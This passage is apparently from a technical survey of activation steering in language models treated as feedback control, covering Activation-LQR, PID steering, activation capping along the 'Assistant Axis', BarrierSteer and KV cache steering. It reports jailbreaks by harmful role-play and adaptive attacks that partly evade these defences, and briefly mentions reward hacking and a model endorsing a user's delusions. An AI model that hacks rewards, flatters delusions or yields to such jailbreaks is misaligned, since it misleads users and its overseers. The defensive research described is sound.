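A layer's Jacobian changes with the activation, so the best gains differ from prompt to prompt. Recomputing them for each token would be far too slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute them once. To justify this, they sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs. Their score measures how closely the few output directions in which each Jacobian stretches most line up, with each direction weighted by the amount of stretching. The score is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

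For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, such as clouds, it was more even across layers and still about 0.5 in the middle. The other models tested showed similar patterns. Prompts about code and prompts in Japanese resembled each other less than prompts within either group did, but more than expected by chance.

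The score compares output directions but not the inputs that produce them, so it can miss differences between prompts. Suppose a layer turns (x, y) into (x, 0) for one prompt and into (y, 0) for another. The score is 1, but a deviation of (1, 0) passes through unchanged for the first prompt and becomes zero for the second. Activation-LQR needs A_k to act on one particular input, v_k, in the same way for every prompt. Comparing A_k v_k across prompts would have tested this directly.

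In *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared whole Jacobians, inputs included, in a video generation model. A full Jacobian would have taken more than 30 million gigabytes, so they kept only the 64 directions that best separate prompts with a feature from prompts without it. Across 20 prompts, these reduced Jacobians differed from each other much less than random matrices do. Random matrices are a weak baseline, because they lack the identity part that the residual stream gives every layer's Jacobian. This identity part is also a reason to expect reused gains to work tolerably well, especially in late layers, where Fernando and Guitchounts found that it makes up more of the Jacobian.

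### The tracking bound

Skifstad and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the feature strength can stray from its setpoint. Write Φ_{k,i} for the product of the controlled Jacobians, A_j − K_j, from layer i to layer k − 1. The error in strength at layer k is then at most

|v_kᵀ Φ_{k,1} δ_1| + sum over earlier layers i of ‖v_kᵀ Φ_{k,i+1}‖ (‖ε_i‖ + ½ L_i ‖δ_i‖²)

The first term is the initial deviation after passing through the controlled layers. In the sum, ε_i measures how far the sequence of average activations is from one the model could produce itself, and L_i measures how quickly the layer's Jacobian changes as the activation moves. The limit is of the input-to-state type described earlier, so errors can persist as long as their sources do.

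The guarantee holds only for small deviations because the deviation is squared in the bound. Suppose the controlled layers halve every deviation, ε is 0 and L is 0.1. A deviation of 4 can become at most 2.8 at the next layer, so it shrinks. For a deviation of 20, the bound is 30, so it doesn't rule out growth.

The proof also covers a controller that reacts to the whole deviation, with u_k = −K_k δ_k, whereas Activation-LQR reacts only to the component along v_k. In the worked layer, a deviation of (0.8, 0.6) is perpendicular to v, so Activation-LQR doesn't react to it. The layer turns it into (1.1, 0.6), but the controller in the proof would have reduced it to (0.55, 0.3). If v is the same at the next layer, (1.1, 0.6) has a component of 0.18 along it, so part of the uncorrected deviation has become an error in the steered feature.

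The proof also assumes that the target activations have exactly the target strength at every layer. In the toy example, the average of the wanted examples meets this condition only at λ = 0.16, and an experimenter who tunes λ for low toxicity will rarely choose a value that meets it.

In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the measured deviation stayed below the limit at every layer. Skifstad and colleagues took each L_i to be the largest value they saw in sampled runs, so the limit is an estimate and not a true worst case. With Japanese prompts and a target taken from a prompt about code, the limit became much looser while the tracking stayed stable. This is mildly encouraging about the controller, but it also shows that the limit predicts the error poorly. Neither result is evidence about the generated text, since a model could track the feature strength perfectly and still write something toxic.

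### Toxicity and its costs

Skifstad and colleagues tested toxicity in eight models, with five runs of 1,000 prompts for each method. They looked at MMLU accuracy and perplexity only after tuning. Each cell in the table gives toxicity (%), perplexity of the generated text, and MMLU accuracy (%), in that order. S-PID is their live version of PID steering.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
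|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.16 / 8.95 / 54.5 | 5.14 / 6.74 / 66.0 | 3.26 / 8.30 / 79.4 |
| ActAdd | 1.10 / 11.42 / 35.8 | 0.56 / 12.56 / 47.8 | 0.16 / 10.81 / 61.2 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50 / 8.70 / 54.6 | 0.72 / 7.92 / 66.1 | 3.64 / 10.03 / 78.5 |
| PID-AcT | 0.86 / 8.20 / 54.0 | 0.70 / 7.59 / 66.8 | 3.52 / 8.99 / 78.5 |
| S-PID | 0.80 / 11.68 / 53.2 | 0.66 / 8.10 / 65.8 | 0.60 / 8.17 / 78.6 |
| Activation-LQR | 0.18 / 12.26 / 53.6 | 0.12 / 8.35 / 67.1 | 0.12 / 9.01 / 78.5 |

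Activation-LQR left the least toxicity in all three models and hardly changed MMLU accuracy. The reductions were roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold according to the paper's text, but its figures for all eight models range from 5-fold in Llama-3.1-70B to 110-fold in Llama-3.2-1B.

Activation-LQR raises perplexity considerably in small models. The increase was 37% in Gemma-2-2B, 24% in Llama-3-8B, 9% in Qwen-2.5-14B and 3% in Qwen-2.5-32B, and in Qwen-2.5-3B perplexity more than doubled, from 8.96 to 22.35. Mean-AcT is arguably the better choice in Gemma-2-2B, because it did not raise perplexity and left 25 toxic texts out of 5,000, compared with 9 for Activation-LQR and 208 without steering. The case for Activation-LQR is stronger in Llama-3-8B, where it left a sixth as much toxicity as Mean-AcT with only slightly higher perplexity.

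Fixed vectors can also remove nearly all toxicity. In Qwen-2.5-14B, ActAdd left 8 toxic texts out of 5,000 and Activation-LQR left 6, which is no real difference. But ActAdd lowered MMLU accuracy by 18 points. Fixed vectors probably don't have to cause that loss, since Mean-AcT also adds constants and cut toxicity about eightfold in Gemma and sevenfold in Llama without lowering MMLU accuracy.

Feedback would presumably help most on unfamiliar text. Skifstad and colleagues took vectors computed from RealToxicityPrompts and tested them on the Jigsaw comments, where Activation-LQR cut toxicity from 7.18% to 0.24% in Llama-3-8B and from 3.44% to zero in Gemma-2-9B. They didn't test fixed vectors on Jigsaw, so it is unclear whether feedback caused the reductions.

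### Truthfulness

The truthfulness trial used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by giving noncommittal answers. ODESteer also adjusts its steering to the activation. Each cell gives the score, then MMLU accuracy, both in per cent.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
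|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.6 / 51.9 | 46.2 / 64.7 | 53.2 / 78.8 | 55.3 / 82.8 |
| ODESteer | 63.5 / 52.9 | 62.4 / 59.6 | 71.6 / 78.1 | – |
| S-PID | 58.3 / 50.8 | 63.0 / 64.4 | 61.5 / 75.9 | 78.5 / 79.2 |
| Activation-LQR | 67.8 / 48.8 | 63.6 / 65.0 | 76.3 / 71.7 | 84.7 / 75.4 |

Activation-LQR had the highest score in all four models, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by about seven points in the two Qwen models. ODESteer makes a better tradeoff for Qwen-2.5-14B, where it scored 4.7 points lower but reduced MMLU accuracy very little. In Llama-3-8B, the top three scores are too close to rank.

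The gains may also be somewhat inflated. Skifstad and colleagues computed the steering vectors from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and tested on the open-ended version, which contains the same questions. Unless they set some questions aside, they built the vectors from the test questions and their correct answers. Every method that used these examples had the same advantage, so the overlap affects the size of the gains more than the ranking of the methods.

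### PID steering with and without live measurement

Of these methods, S-PID comes closest to testing the effect of closing the loop, because it applies PID-AcT's three terms to the error α_k that it measures in the current run instead of to average gaps from training prompts.

Measuring activations live, as S-PID does, made almost no difference to toxicity in Gemma-2-2B (0.86% without live measurement, 0.80% with it) or Llama-3-8B (0.70% and 0.66%), and S-PID had higher perplexity in both. The difference was large in Qwen-2.5-14B (3.52% and 0.60%), where S-PID also had slightly lower perplexity. Toxicity was also lower with S-PID in Gemma-2-9B (0.96% and 0.20%). In the two smallest Llama and Qwen models, S-PID raised perplexity to 192 and 376, so its toxicity figures there mean little.

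With PID-AcT, Qwen-2.5-14B was slightly more toxic than with no steering, so the result is weaker evidence for feedback than it first appears. Mean-AcT also failed on this model, whereas ActAdd's fixed vectors nearly eliminated toxicity. The problem was probably specific to how Mean-AcT and PID-AcT obtain their vectors, or to how they were tuned for this model.

The two versions of PID also have different targets. PID-AcT is meant to match the average unwanted example to the average wanted one, while S-PID's target is λμ_k, which may lie far beyond the wanted average. This farther target could lower toxicity even without feedback. To separate the effect of the target from that of feedback, one could run S-PID on the training prompts, record its average push at each layer, and apply those same pushes to the test prompts. Skifstad and colleagues do not report such a test.

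The truthfulness results can't show whether S-PID or PID-AcT works better on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the two models where toxicity showed no difference. The paper prints identical PID-AcT truthfulness figures, including spreads, for both models, so at least one set must be a copying error. On Qwen-2.5-14B, S-PID scored 61.5 and PID-AcT scored 53.3, no better than the unsteered model.

The retest also provides evidence about the integral and derivative terms. Nguyen and colleagues state that PID steering "consistently outperforms existing approaches", but in the retest PID-AcT left more toxicity than Mean-AcT in Gemma-2-2B (0.86% against 0.50%). The difference is a little under two standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that PID-AcT is worse, but it doesn't support the claim of a consistent advantage. PID-AcT had lower perplexity in all six models where the retest included both methods,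 so the higher toxicity may only reflect weaker steering.

### Whether the planning helps

S-PID and Activation-LQR measure the same error, but only Activation-LQR uses the Jacobians. Skifstad and colleagues compared the two at the same values of λ on especially toxic prompts. Each cell gives the percentage toxicity, then the share of distinct word pairs in the output. A sharp fall in that share indicates repetitive text.

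| λ | Gemma-2-2B, S-PID | Gemma-2-2B, Activation-LQR | Llama-3-8B, S-PID | Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 33.2 / 0.62 | 33.2 / 0.62 | 39.7 / 0.69 | 39.7 / 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 13.9 / 0.68 | 19.2 / 0.63 | 15.0 / 0.72 | 19.2 / 0.62 |
| 1 | 4.5 / 0.66 | 12.4 / 0.62 | 2.7 / 0.54 | 13.2 / 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 / 0.58 | 6.9 / 0.63 | 0.7 / 0.27 | 7.6 / 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.0 / 0.26 | 2.4 / 0.62 | 0.3 / 0.19 | 3.7 / 0.58 |
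| 2.5 | – | 1.0 / 0.56 | – | 1.3 / 0.55 |

At the same λ, S-PID removes more toxicity than Activation-LQR and then collapses into repetition. Skifstad and colleagues conclude that planning helps when the target is extreme. But equal λ doesn't mean equal steering, because Activation-LQR penalizes large interventions and has no integral term, so it probably stops further short of its setpoint. It is fairer to compare settings that reach similar toxicity. In Gemma-2-2B, S-PID at λ = 1.5 then does at least as well as Activation-LQR at λ = 2.5, with less toxicity and slightly more variety. In Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR at λ = 2.5 produces clearly more variety than S-PID at λ = 1.5, but slightly more toxicity.

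Activation-LQR's output changes gradually as λ rises, whereas S-PID's can go from useful to incoherent between one setting and the next. This makes it easier to choose a workable setting for Activation-LQR without checking thousands of outputs.

### A closer test of closing the loop

The trial that best isolates live measurement works across tokens at a single layer. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, keep the steering vector and its strength fixed and let a controller decide which tokens to steer. Their method, CLABS, measures the feature strength at each token in standard deviations from its usual level. The error e is 0.75 minus that value, and ē is a running average of the error over about the last five tokens. The method then steers the token with probability

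p = p₀ + 1.0 e + 0.2 ē

limited to the range from 0 to 1. For example, a token with an error of 0.25 after a run of tokens averaging 0.5 has a probability 0.35 above p₀. The experimenter sets p₀ so that the method steers a chosen share of all tokens.

The table compares versions that each steer half the tokens of Gemma-2-2B. The reduction in toxicity is the drop in a classifier's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The unsteered model's perplexity was 8.4.

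| What decides the probability | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same for every token) | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Average recent error only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

With the same vector, strength and number of steered tokens, feedback doubled the reduction and harmed fluency less. Most of the benefit came from responding to the current error. The further increase from 0.21 to 0.24 is less certain because the spreads across three runs were about 0.02.

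The baseline is not fully open-loop, because Eshraghi and colleagues limit the strength after steering in every version. The advantage also depends on steering only some of the tokens, because the methods converge as the share grows and nearly every token is steered. But steering every token raised perplexity on ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 41.2, while CLABS raised it to 23.9 when it steered half of them.

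Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that their loop is stable if alignment responds linearly to steering and the probability never reaches 0 or 1. The second condition is unlikely to hold in their trial, because with a gain of 1.0 the probability goes from 0 to 1 over one standard deviation of feature strength, so it must reach a limit at many tokens. By their own analysis, the averaged error reduces the steady-state error but does not remove it, because old values fade from the average.

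Feedback also helped in the language-switching trial by Finlayson and colleagues, where adapting the strength at one layer beat a tuned fixed strength. Feedback probably improves less on a well-tuned constant push, which already helps most tokens, than on a limited number of pushes applied at random, many of which are wasted.

### Later work

No other group appears to have repeated the Activation-LQR trials. Skifstad and colleagues described the results as "state-of-the-art" in their preprint but dropped that description from the abstract they published for the ICML machine-learning conference.

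The nearest follow-up is a video controller by Hong and colleagues, from the same laboratory, which uses the same law in the reduced space. On a set of unsafe prompts, it cut the share of videos with forbidden content from 36.9% to 14.6%, while the best competing method reached 26.1%. Its videos were also less similar in content to the unsteered ones than those of any competing method. Some loss of similarity is unavoidable when the original content must be removed. The competing methods were different methods altogether, so this trial doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either.

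Some controllers take their feedback from outside the network. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the activations of selected neurons to steer models that control robots. Its controller measures the quantity being steered, such as a height with a target of twice its starting value, and adjusts the neurons as the task proceeds. Height is easy to measure while a robot moves, but a similar controller for toxicity or truthfulness would need a reliable judge of the text as the model writes it.

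## Clamps, caps and barriers

Activation-LQR plans its interventions across all layers. Simpler rules measure an activation's strength along one direction and correct it at the same layer, and barrier methods replace the direction with a learned boundary. The formula for such a rule is often enough to determine what happens to the activation at the steered layer, but finding out whether the model then behaves differently requires testing its output. Most of those tests steer a single layer.

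### Four rules on two activations

In the toy example of polite and rude prompts, the direction is v = (0.6, −0.8) and the target is the polite average, which has strength 0.8. The activation (0, 8) is far below the target, with strength −6.4, and (6, 1) is above it, with strength 2.8. The table shows what four rules do to these two activations, where x is the measured strength.

| Rule | Push along v | New strength of (0, 8) | New strength of (6, 1) |
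|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | 5 | −1.4 | 7.8 |
| Set the strength to 0.8 | 0.8 − x | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Remove the component | −x | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the strength at 0.8 or above | 0.8 − x if x is below 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Adding is open-loop, and the other three rules use feedback. Setting the strength, which researchers usually call clamping, is proportional control with a gain of 1. The correction is applied where the strength is measured, so the strength reaches its target at once. Removal is clamping with a target of zero. The last rule is a floor, with a gain of 1 below the limit and 0 above it. A cap sets an upper limit instead, so the two gains are swapped.

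Zero is not necessarily neutral. The midpoint between the polite and rude averages is −1.7, so setting the component to zero leaves every activation on the polite side.

A cap can only reduce strength that is already there. Meek and colleagues therefore use caps against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task, and floors to make a model refer to written rules it would otherwise ignore. They noticed that the strength along their hacking direction was volatile just before a hack, which suggests short spikes more than a sustained shift. A cap suits spikes because it doesn't act on the tokens between them.

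### Repeating a rule at successive layers

Suppose four layers apply the same rule along the same v and otherwise pass the activation on unchanged. Adding takes the two strengths to 13.6 and 22.8. Under the other rules, the strengths stay at their values after the first layer because the later corrections are zero. If each layer also lowers the strength by 1, clamping adds 1 back at every later layer, so the total correction keeps growing while the strength stays at its target.

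Clamping can still cause a large total change if the direction changes from layer to layer. Starting from (0, 0), setting the strength to 5 along (1, 0) and then along (0, 1) gives (5, 5), which has length 7.1. Doing the same along four directions, all at right angles to each other, would give length 10. If the second direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the result is (6.2, 1.6), so the second clamp pushes the strength along (1, 0) past its target of 5.

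The most direct comparison of adding and clamping comes from text-to-speech. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for speaking rate from recordings they had artificially slowed down or sped up. They steered one layer, about halfway up the network, at every generated token. The table compares adding and clamping for a strong slow-down, with the same direction and setting for both.

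| System | Word errors, unsteered | Word errors, adding | Word errors, clamping | Never finished, adding | Never finished, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 6.6% | 86.1% | 8.6% | 92% | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | 13.5% | 40.6% | 9.1% | 25% | 0% |
| CosyVoice2 | 7.3% | 55.3% | 16.2% | 0% | 0% |

At equal settings in Qwen3-TTS, adding cut the speaking rate from 3.54 words per second to 0.56, while clamping cut it to 2.14, so adding may have failed partly because it steered harder. When Verdini and colleagues tuned both rules to change speed by the same moderate amount, the better rule depended on the model. They also repeated the steering over tokens, so the trial doesn't measure what happens across layers.

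### Capping along the Assistant Axis

The best-known use of a floor does act at several layers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), from researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, introduces a direction that runs from a model's average activation when playing various characters to its average when answering as its usual assistant self. The researchers call their rule activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

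If the threshold τ is 10, an activation with strength 7 gets a push of 3 along v, and one with strength 12 gets none. The threshold used was the 25th percentile of strengths in a large sample of assistant and role-play responses. That is roughly the average strength of an ordinary assistant response, so the floor probably also slightly changes many ordinary responses.

The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, at every token. The test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, here by giving it a harmful character to play. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In a conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen endorsed a user's delusions without capping, but hedged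 when the conversation was replayed with capping.

These jailbreaks originally worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut still leaves roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The researchers used results on these same tests to choose the layers and threshold, so the effect on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

They found that capping was useful only when it covered several layers at once. If the layers preserved the corrected strength and the axis kept the same direction, the first cap would make the others redundant. So either later layers lower the strength again, or the axis at each layer captures something that the previous layer's axis missed.

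A threshold that suits one kind of text can be wrong for another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured Qwen3-32B's activations for ordinary assistant responses in 31 languages. English was the only language in which the average response lay above the English threshold. In the other 30, an English cap would shift the activations of even ordinary responses, and the shifts would be largest in languages with little text on the web. They measured only activations, so the effect of these shifts on the text is unknown.

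### Self-healing networks

A floor defines the normal range along one direction. The image-classifier controllers that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022 do so for the whole activation, with a surface of normal activations as the target. Their theory splits a disturbance into a part along the surface, z∥, and a part at right angles to it, z⊥. If the layers only rotate activations, and c is the penalty on large corrections, the error after t layers satisfies

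error² = (c/(1 + c))^(2t) · ‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖²

With c = 0.25, each layer keeps a fifth of the off-surface part of a disturbance, so an off-surface disturbance of 1 shrinks to 0.008 after three layers. A disturbance of 1 along the surface stays at 1 however many layers have controllers. The bound is looser for layers that stretch activations, and in nonlinear networks it holds only for small disturbances.

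This limits how useful self-healing could be for steering. Language models are trained on plenty of toxic text, so toxic activations presumably lie on or near the surface of normal ones, where the controllers would not correct them.

The robustness results looked impressive at the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a strong attack reduced five ordinary classifiers to zero accuracy. With the controllers they scored between 64% and 87%, depending on the classifier and the type of attack, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by one to three points. But the attacker knew only the classifier, not the controllers. In three classifiers already trained to resist attacks, the controllers added 16 to 18 points against such an attacker, and less than one point against an attacker who knew about them. (The second test used a simpler model of the surface, which may explain part of the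 difference.)

*PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models that classify text. The earlier controllers solved an optimisation problem for every input, whereas the new ones project the activation onto a flat subspace, with gains computed in advance. With a penalty weight of 1, these gains match those in the earlier Activation-LQR example. The experiments used only proportional and derivative terms, despite the paper's title.

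The largest model tested, OPT-1.3B, classified whether one sentence follows from another. Under four attacks that alter words, the controller raised its accuracy from 17–49% to 42–63%. On unaltered text, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 88.7%. These tests measure only classification, so they don't show how such controllers would affect generated text.

### BarrierSteer

Barrier methods replace the normal range with a safe region learned from labelled examples. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains small neural networks on a language model's activations at layer 20. Each network learns to map an activation h to a number b(h) that is positive for safe responses and negative for harmful ones. The labels apply to whole responses, so every token of a harmful response counts as unsafe, even the harmless words.

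The method, BarrierSteer, acts when the activation h_t at token t has a negative b. It looks for the step u from the previous token's activation that stays closest to the natural step, h_t − h_{t−1}, and satisfies

∇b(h_t)·u + α b(h_t) ≥ 0

Here ∇b is the gradient, the direction in which b rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. The new activation is h_{t−1} + u. The table shows this rule applied to a barrier with a constant slope of 1, using α = 0.01 as in the main trial.

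| b at the previous token | b at this token, unsteered | b at this token, steered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2.01 |
| −3 | −4 | −2.96 |
| −4 | −3 | −3 |

This is the smallest push that satisfies the condition, which can differ from the smallest push that reaches the safe region. In the second row, a push of 1 would reach the boundary, but the rule pushes by 3.01 because b is not allowed to fall while the activation is outside. In the third row, the activation stays outside and recovers by only about 1%. In the fourth row, there is no push because b is already rising fast enough. This behaviour matches the theorem, by which an activation inside the region stays there and one outside approaches it exponentially, provided that b is smooth and the step from token to token approximates how the activation moves.

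The trial compared BarrierSteer with a fixed vector and with removal, both at the same layer. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that produced harmful text. The known attacks use nine methods that also generated the training data, but with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model and attack | Undefended | Fixed vector | Removal | BarrierSteer |
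|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, known | 19.5 | 19.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, adaptive | 70 | 62 | 32 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B, known | 51.2 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 0.8 |
| Ministral-8B, adaptive | 74 | 78 | 80 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B, known | 6.1 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama2-7B, adaptive | 72 | 70 | 80 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, known | 23.9 | 19.1 | 17.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, adaptive | 62 | 58 | 60 | 25 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the known attacks. Its protection against the adaptive attack ranged from almost complete in Llama to weak in Gemma, where the result also varied widely between runs. Removal protected Gemma better against this attack, but it cut the model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 74% to 50%. The fixed vector had so little effect that its strength may have been too low for a fair comparison.

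In another test, Tran and colleagues used the same barrier only to decide when to apply the fixed vector or removal. Both versions stopped far fewer attacks than BarrierSteer, so measuring the activation helped in choosing the direction and size of the push as well as its timing.

BarrierSteer had little effect on general knowledge and slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. But in Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 25% to 13%. The fixed vector, removal and another constraint-based method all scored between 12% and 13%, so the cause is probably something these methods share, perhaps the way they were run. Raising α to 0.2 in this model cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 29% to 67% and MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 46%.

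### A strict distance from the boundary

An ordinary barrier allows an activation to sit right next to the boundary, where a small error could carry it across. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that maintains a margin from the boundary. The paper models a transformer's depth as continuous time. The controller pushes the first token, and a classifier scores the last token for toxicity. The clearance s is the toxicity threshold minus that score.

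The controller uses a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that becomes infinite at a chosen margin ε:

V(s) = log(s / (s − ε))

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 0.69 at 0.2 and 2.4 at 0.11. The controller lowers V towards its value at a target clearance, here 0.3. Singh and colleagues prove that the clearance then never drops below the lower of 0.3 and its starting value.

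The proof allows pushes of any size. The push required is the shortfall divided by the first token's influence on the score. A shortfall of 0.1 needs a push of 0.1 if the influence is 1, but a push of 100 if it is 0.001. A limit on the push may make the condition impossible to meet, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. This matters in practice because large pushes ruin a model's text.

The guarantee also fails if the activation leaves the region where the first token has any influence. That region excludes points where the classifier's slope is zero, including the least toxic point. The prompt's initial clearance must be above the margin, and if it is below the target, it must already be rising fast enough. The classifier must be smooth or be replaced by a smooth substitute, whose error is subtracted from the margin. Disturbances must be small and enter through the same channel as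 the control.

The controller must also act continuously. The simulation, which had two tokens moving on a circle, approximated this with small steps. Of 150 runs, 1.3% breached the margin, though none crossed the toxicity threshold. Singh and colleagues suspect that the steps caused the breaches. They could test this by making the steps smaller, but this isn't possible in a trained transformer, whose layers are fixed. The typical closest approach to the threshold was 0.34 with the controller and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier, but the controller's pushes were about 56 times as large. Under a worst-case disturbance of 0.1, 18% of runs with the controller crossed the threshold, compared with 55% with the ordinary barrier.

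### What a guarantee says about the text

Keeping activations inside a region prevents harmful text only to the extent that responses whose activations stay there are harmless. None of these theorems limits how often such responses are harmful, so that frequency has to be measured. Activation capping, for example, guarantees that the strength never falls below τ at the capped layers, yet about 40% of the harmful responses remained.

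One reason is that an activation inside the region can still lead to harmful text. A response can be assistant-like and harmful, and a classifier can mistake a harmful activation for a safe one. Attackers look for such cases, so how often they occur on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how often they occur under attack. Another reason is that the guarantee covers only the steered layers. In Qwen 3 32B, ten layers follow the last capped one and can still move the activation towards a harmful answer. Tran and colleagues limit their guarantee to internal representations, and Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed models.

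A floor, a cap or BarrierSteer leaves an activation unchanged if it is inside the rule's region, so if no activation leaves the region, the model generates exactly the text it would have generated without the rule. Adding a fixed vector does not guarantee this, because it changes every activation it is applied to.

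## When steered text is fed back into the model

A guarantee about a single pass through the layers, such as contraction or a minimum feature strength, doesn't cover a whole answer, because steering one token can affect all the tokens after it. To find out how these effects carry over, experimenters can change only the text or only the model's stored activations. Nearly all of these experiments steer a single layer, so they are evidence about how effects build up over tokens, but not about how that build-up combines with steering at many layers.

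### Two routes from one token to the next

At every layer, the model turns each token's activation into a key, which determines how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The model stores these keys and values in the attention cache so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole text for each new token. If an experimenter steers a token at layer 10, the keys and values computed from its steered activations stay in the cache even after the steering stops.

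The generated text can also carry the effect of steering into the next pass. The token the model outputs becomes the input to the bottom layer, so if steering changes that token, the next pass starts from a different embedding.

Suppose the activation is one number, and the layer just above the steered one halves a token's own deviation and adds 0.3 times the deviation in the previous token's cache entry. The experimenter shifts the first token's activation by 2 and then stops steering.

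| Token | Deviation entering the layer | Half of it | Added from the cache | Deviation leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second, same word as without steering | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second, different word | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

In the last row, the first token's deviation was large enough to make the model write "good" instead of "bad", and the activations for those two words differ by 3 when they reach this layer. The deviation doubles from one token to the next, even though the layer halves each token's incoming deviation.

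Steering can affect later tokens through the cache or through the generated text, but only the text route can form a loop. A later token reads a cached value at the layer that stored it, and the effect can only move up from there, so a change that spreads through the cache alone stops at the top layer. A newly chosen token carries the change back to the bottom layer, and this can happen again at every token.

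A deviation has an effect through the text only if it changes which token the model picks. When two tokens are nearly tied, a deviation of 0.01 can change the pick, and the next input then differs by as much as any two words do, so guarantees that small disturbances cause small errors don't apply at this step.

Jaca and colleagues followed a tiny perturbation through a reasoning model's answer. While the perturbed and unperturbed runs produced the same tokens, the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Once a token differed, the distance grew quickly and then levelled off.

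*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* feeds the model's output back as a blend of tokens instead of a single chosen token. In one steered run of a small Qwen model, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token cycle for 2,000 steps, yet small differences in the model's state grew by about 10% per step, nearly doubling each cycle. Repetitive text is therefore weak evidence that the activations have settled. The result doesn't show that ordinary steered text is chaotic, because picking one token discards most of these small differences.

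### Separating the text from the cache

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) measured the two routes separately. They had a model describe two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. During the turns about one zone, they steered the model towards pleasant or unpleasant states. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. Next, they ran the same conversation through the model without steering and asked again. Any effect of steering that remained must have come from the text, and the difference between the two results came from the cache. Both routes influenced the choice in five of the seven models they tested.

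In a second experiment, the model wrote all the descriptions without steering, and Berg and Kaiser steered it only while it reread the turns about one zone. In one conversation with OLMo-2-32B, this raised the odds of choosing the steered zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1, although the text was identical. Steering with the opposite sign during rereading could reverse a preference that the text supported. Most of the models could still repeat the earlier passages about as accurately as before, so an altered cache may not be obvious from either the text or the model's ability to repeat it.

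The effect generally grew as the number of steered visits rose from one to six at the same strength per visit. But when Berg and Kaiser kept the total strength fixed, one visit at full strength usually had more effect than six visits at one-sixth strength, so the effects accumulated but did not compound. This may be because attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, which limits the combined effect of many small changes. The experiments measured only a choice between two labels, so they do not test whether an altered cache makes long answers incoherent.

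### Steering once instead of at every token

If effects persist in the cache, continuous steering may be unnecessary. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that it is also harmful, because pushes accumulate over layers and tokens. They rely mainly on reasoning and on evidence that activation steering is sensitive to its settings, and they don't measure how deviations grow. They instead process the prompt normally, then add vectors once to the cached keys and values of its last token at every layer.

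This prevents amplification within the edited token, because an edit to one layer's cache entry cannot change the same token's entries at other layers. For that reason, Belitsky and colleagues say that it eliminates amplification, but changes can still accumulate across the layers of later tokens. The next token reads an edited entry at layer 1, carries the change up to layer 2, and reads another edited entry there. Its own cache entries then contain the result.

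With cache steering, a single edit can affect a whole answer. Belitsky and colleagues computed the vectors from examples with and without written reasoning, and the edited models reasoned at greater length. Llama-3.2-3B's answers grew from 160 to 285 tokens on average. The model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rose from 74.3% to 79.3%, while activation steering left it at 74.2%. Cache steering scored higher than activation steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and test, though often by only a point or two.

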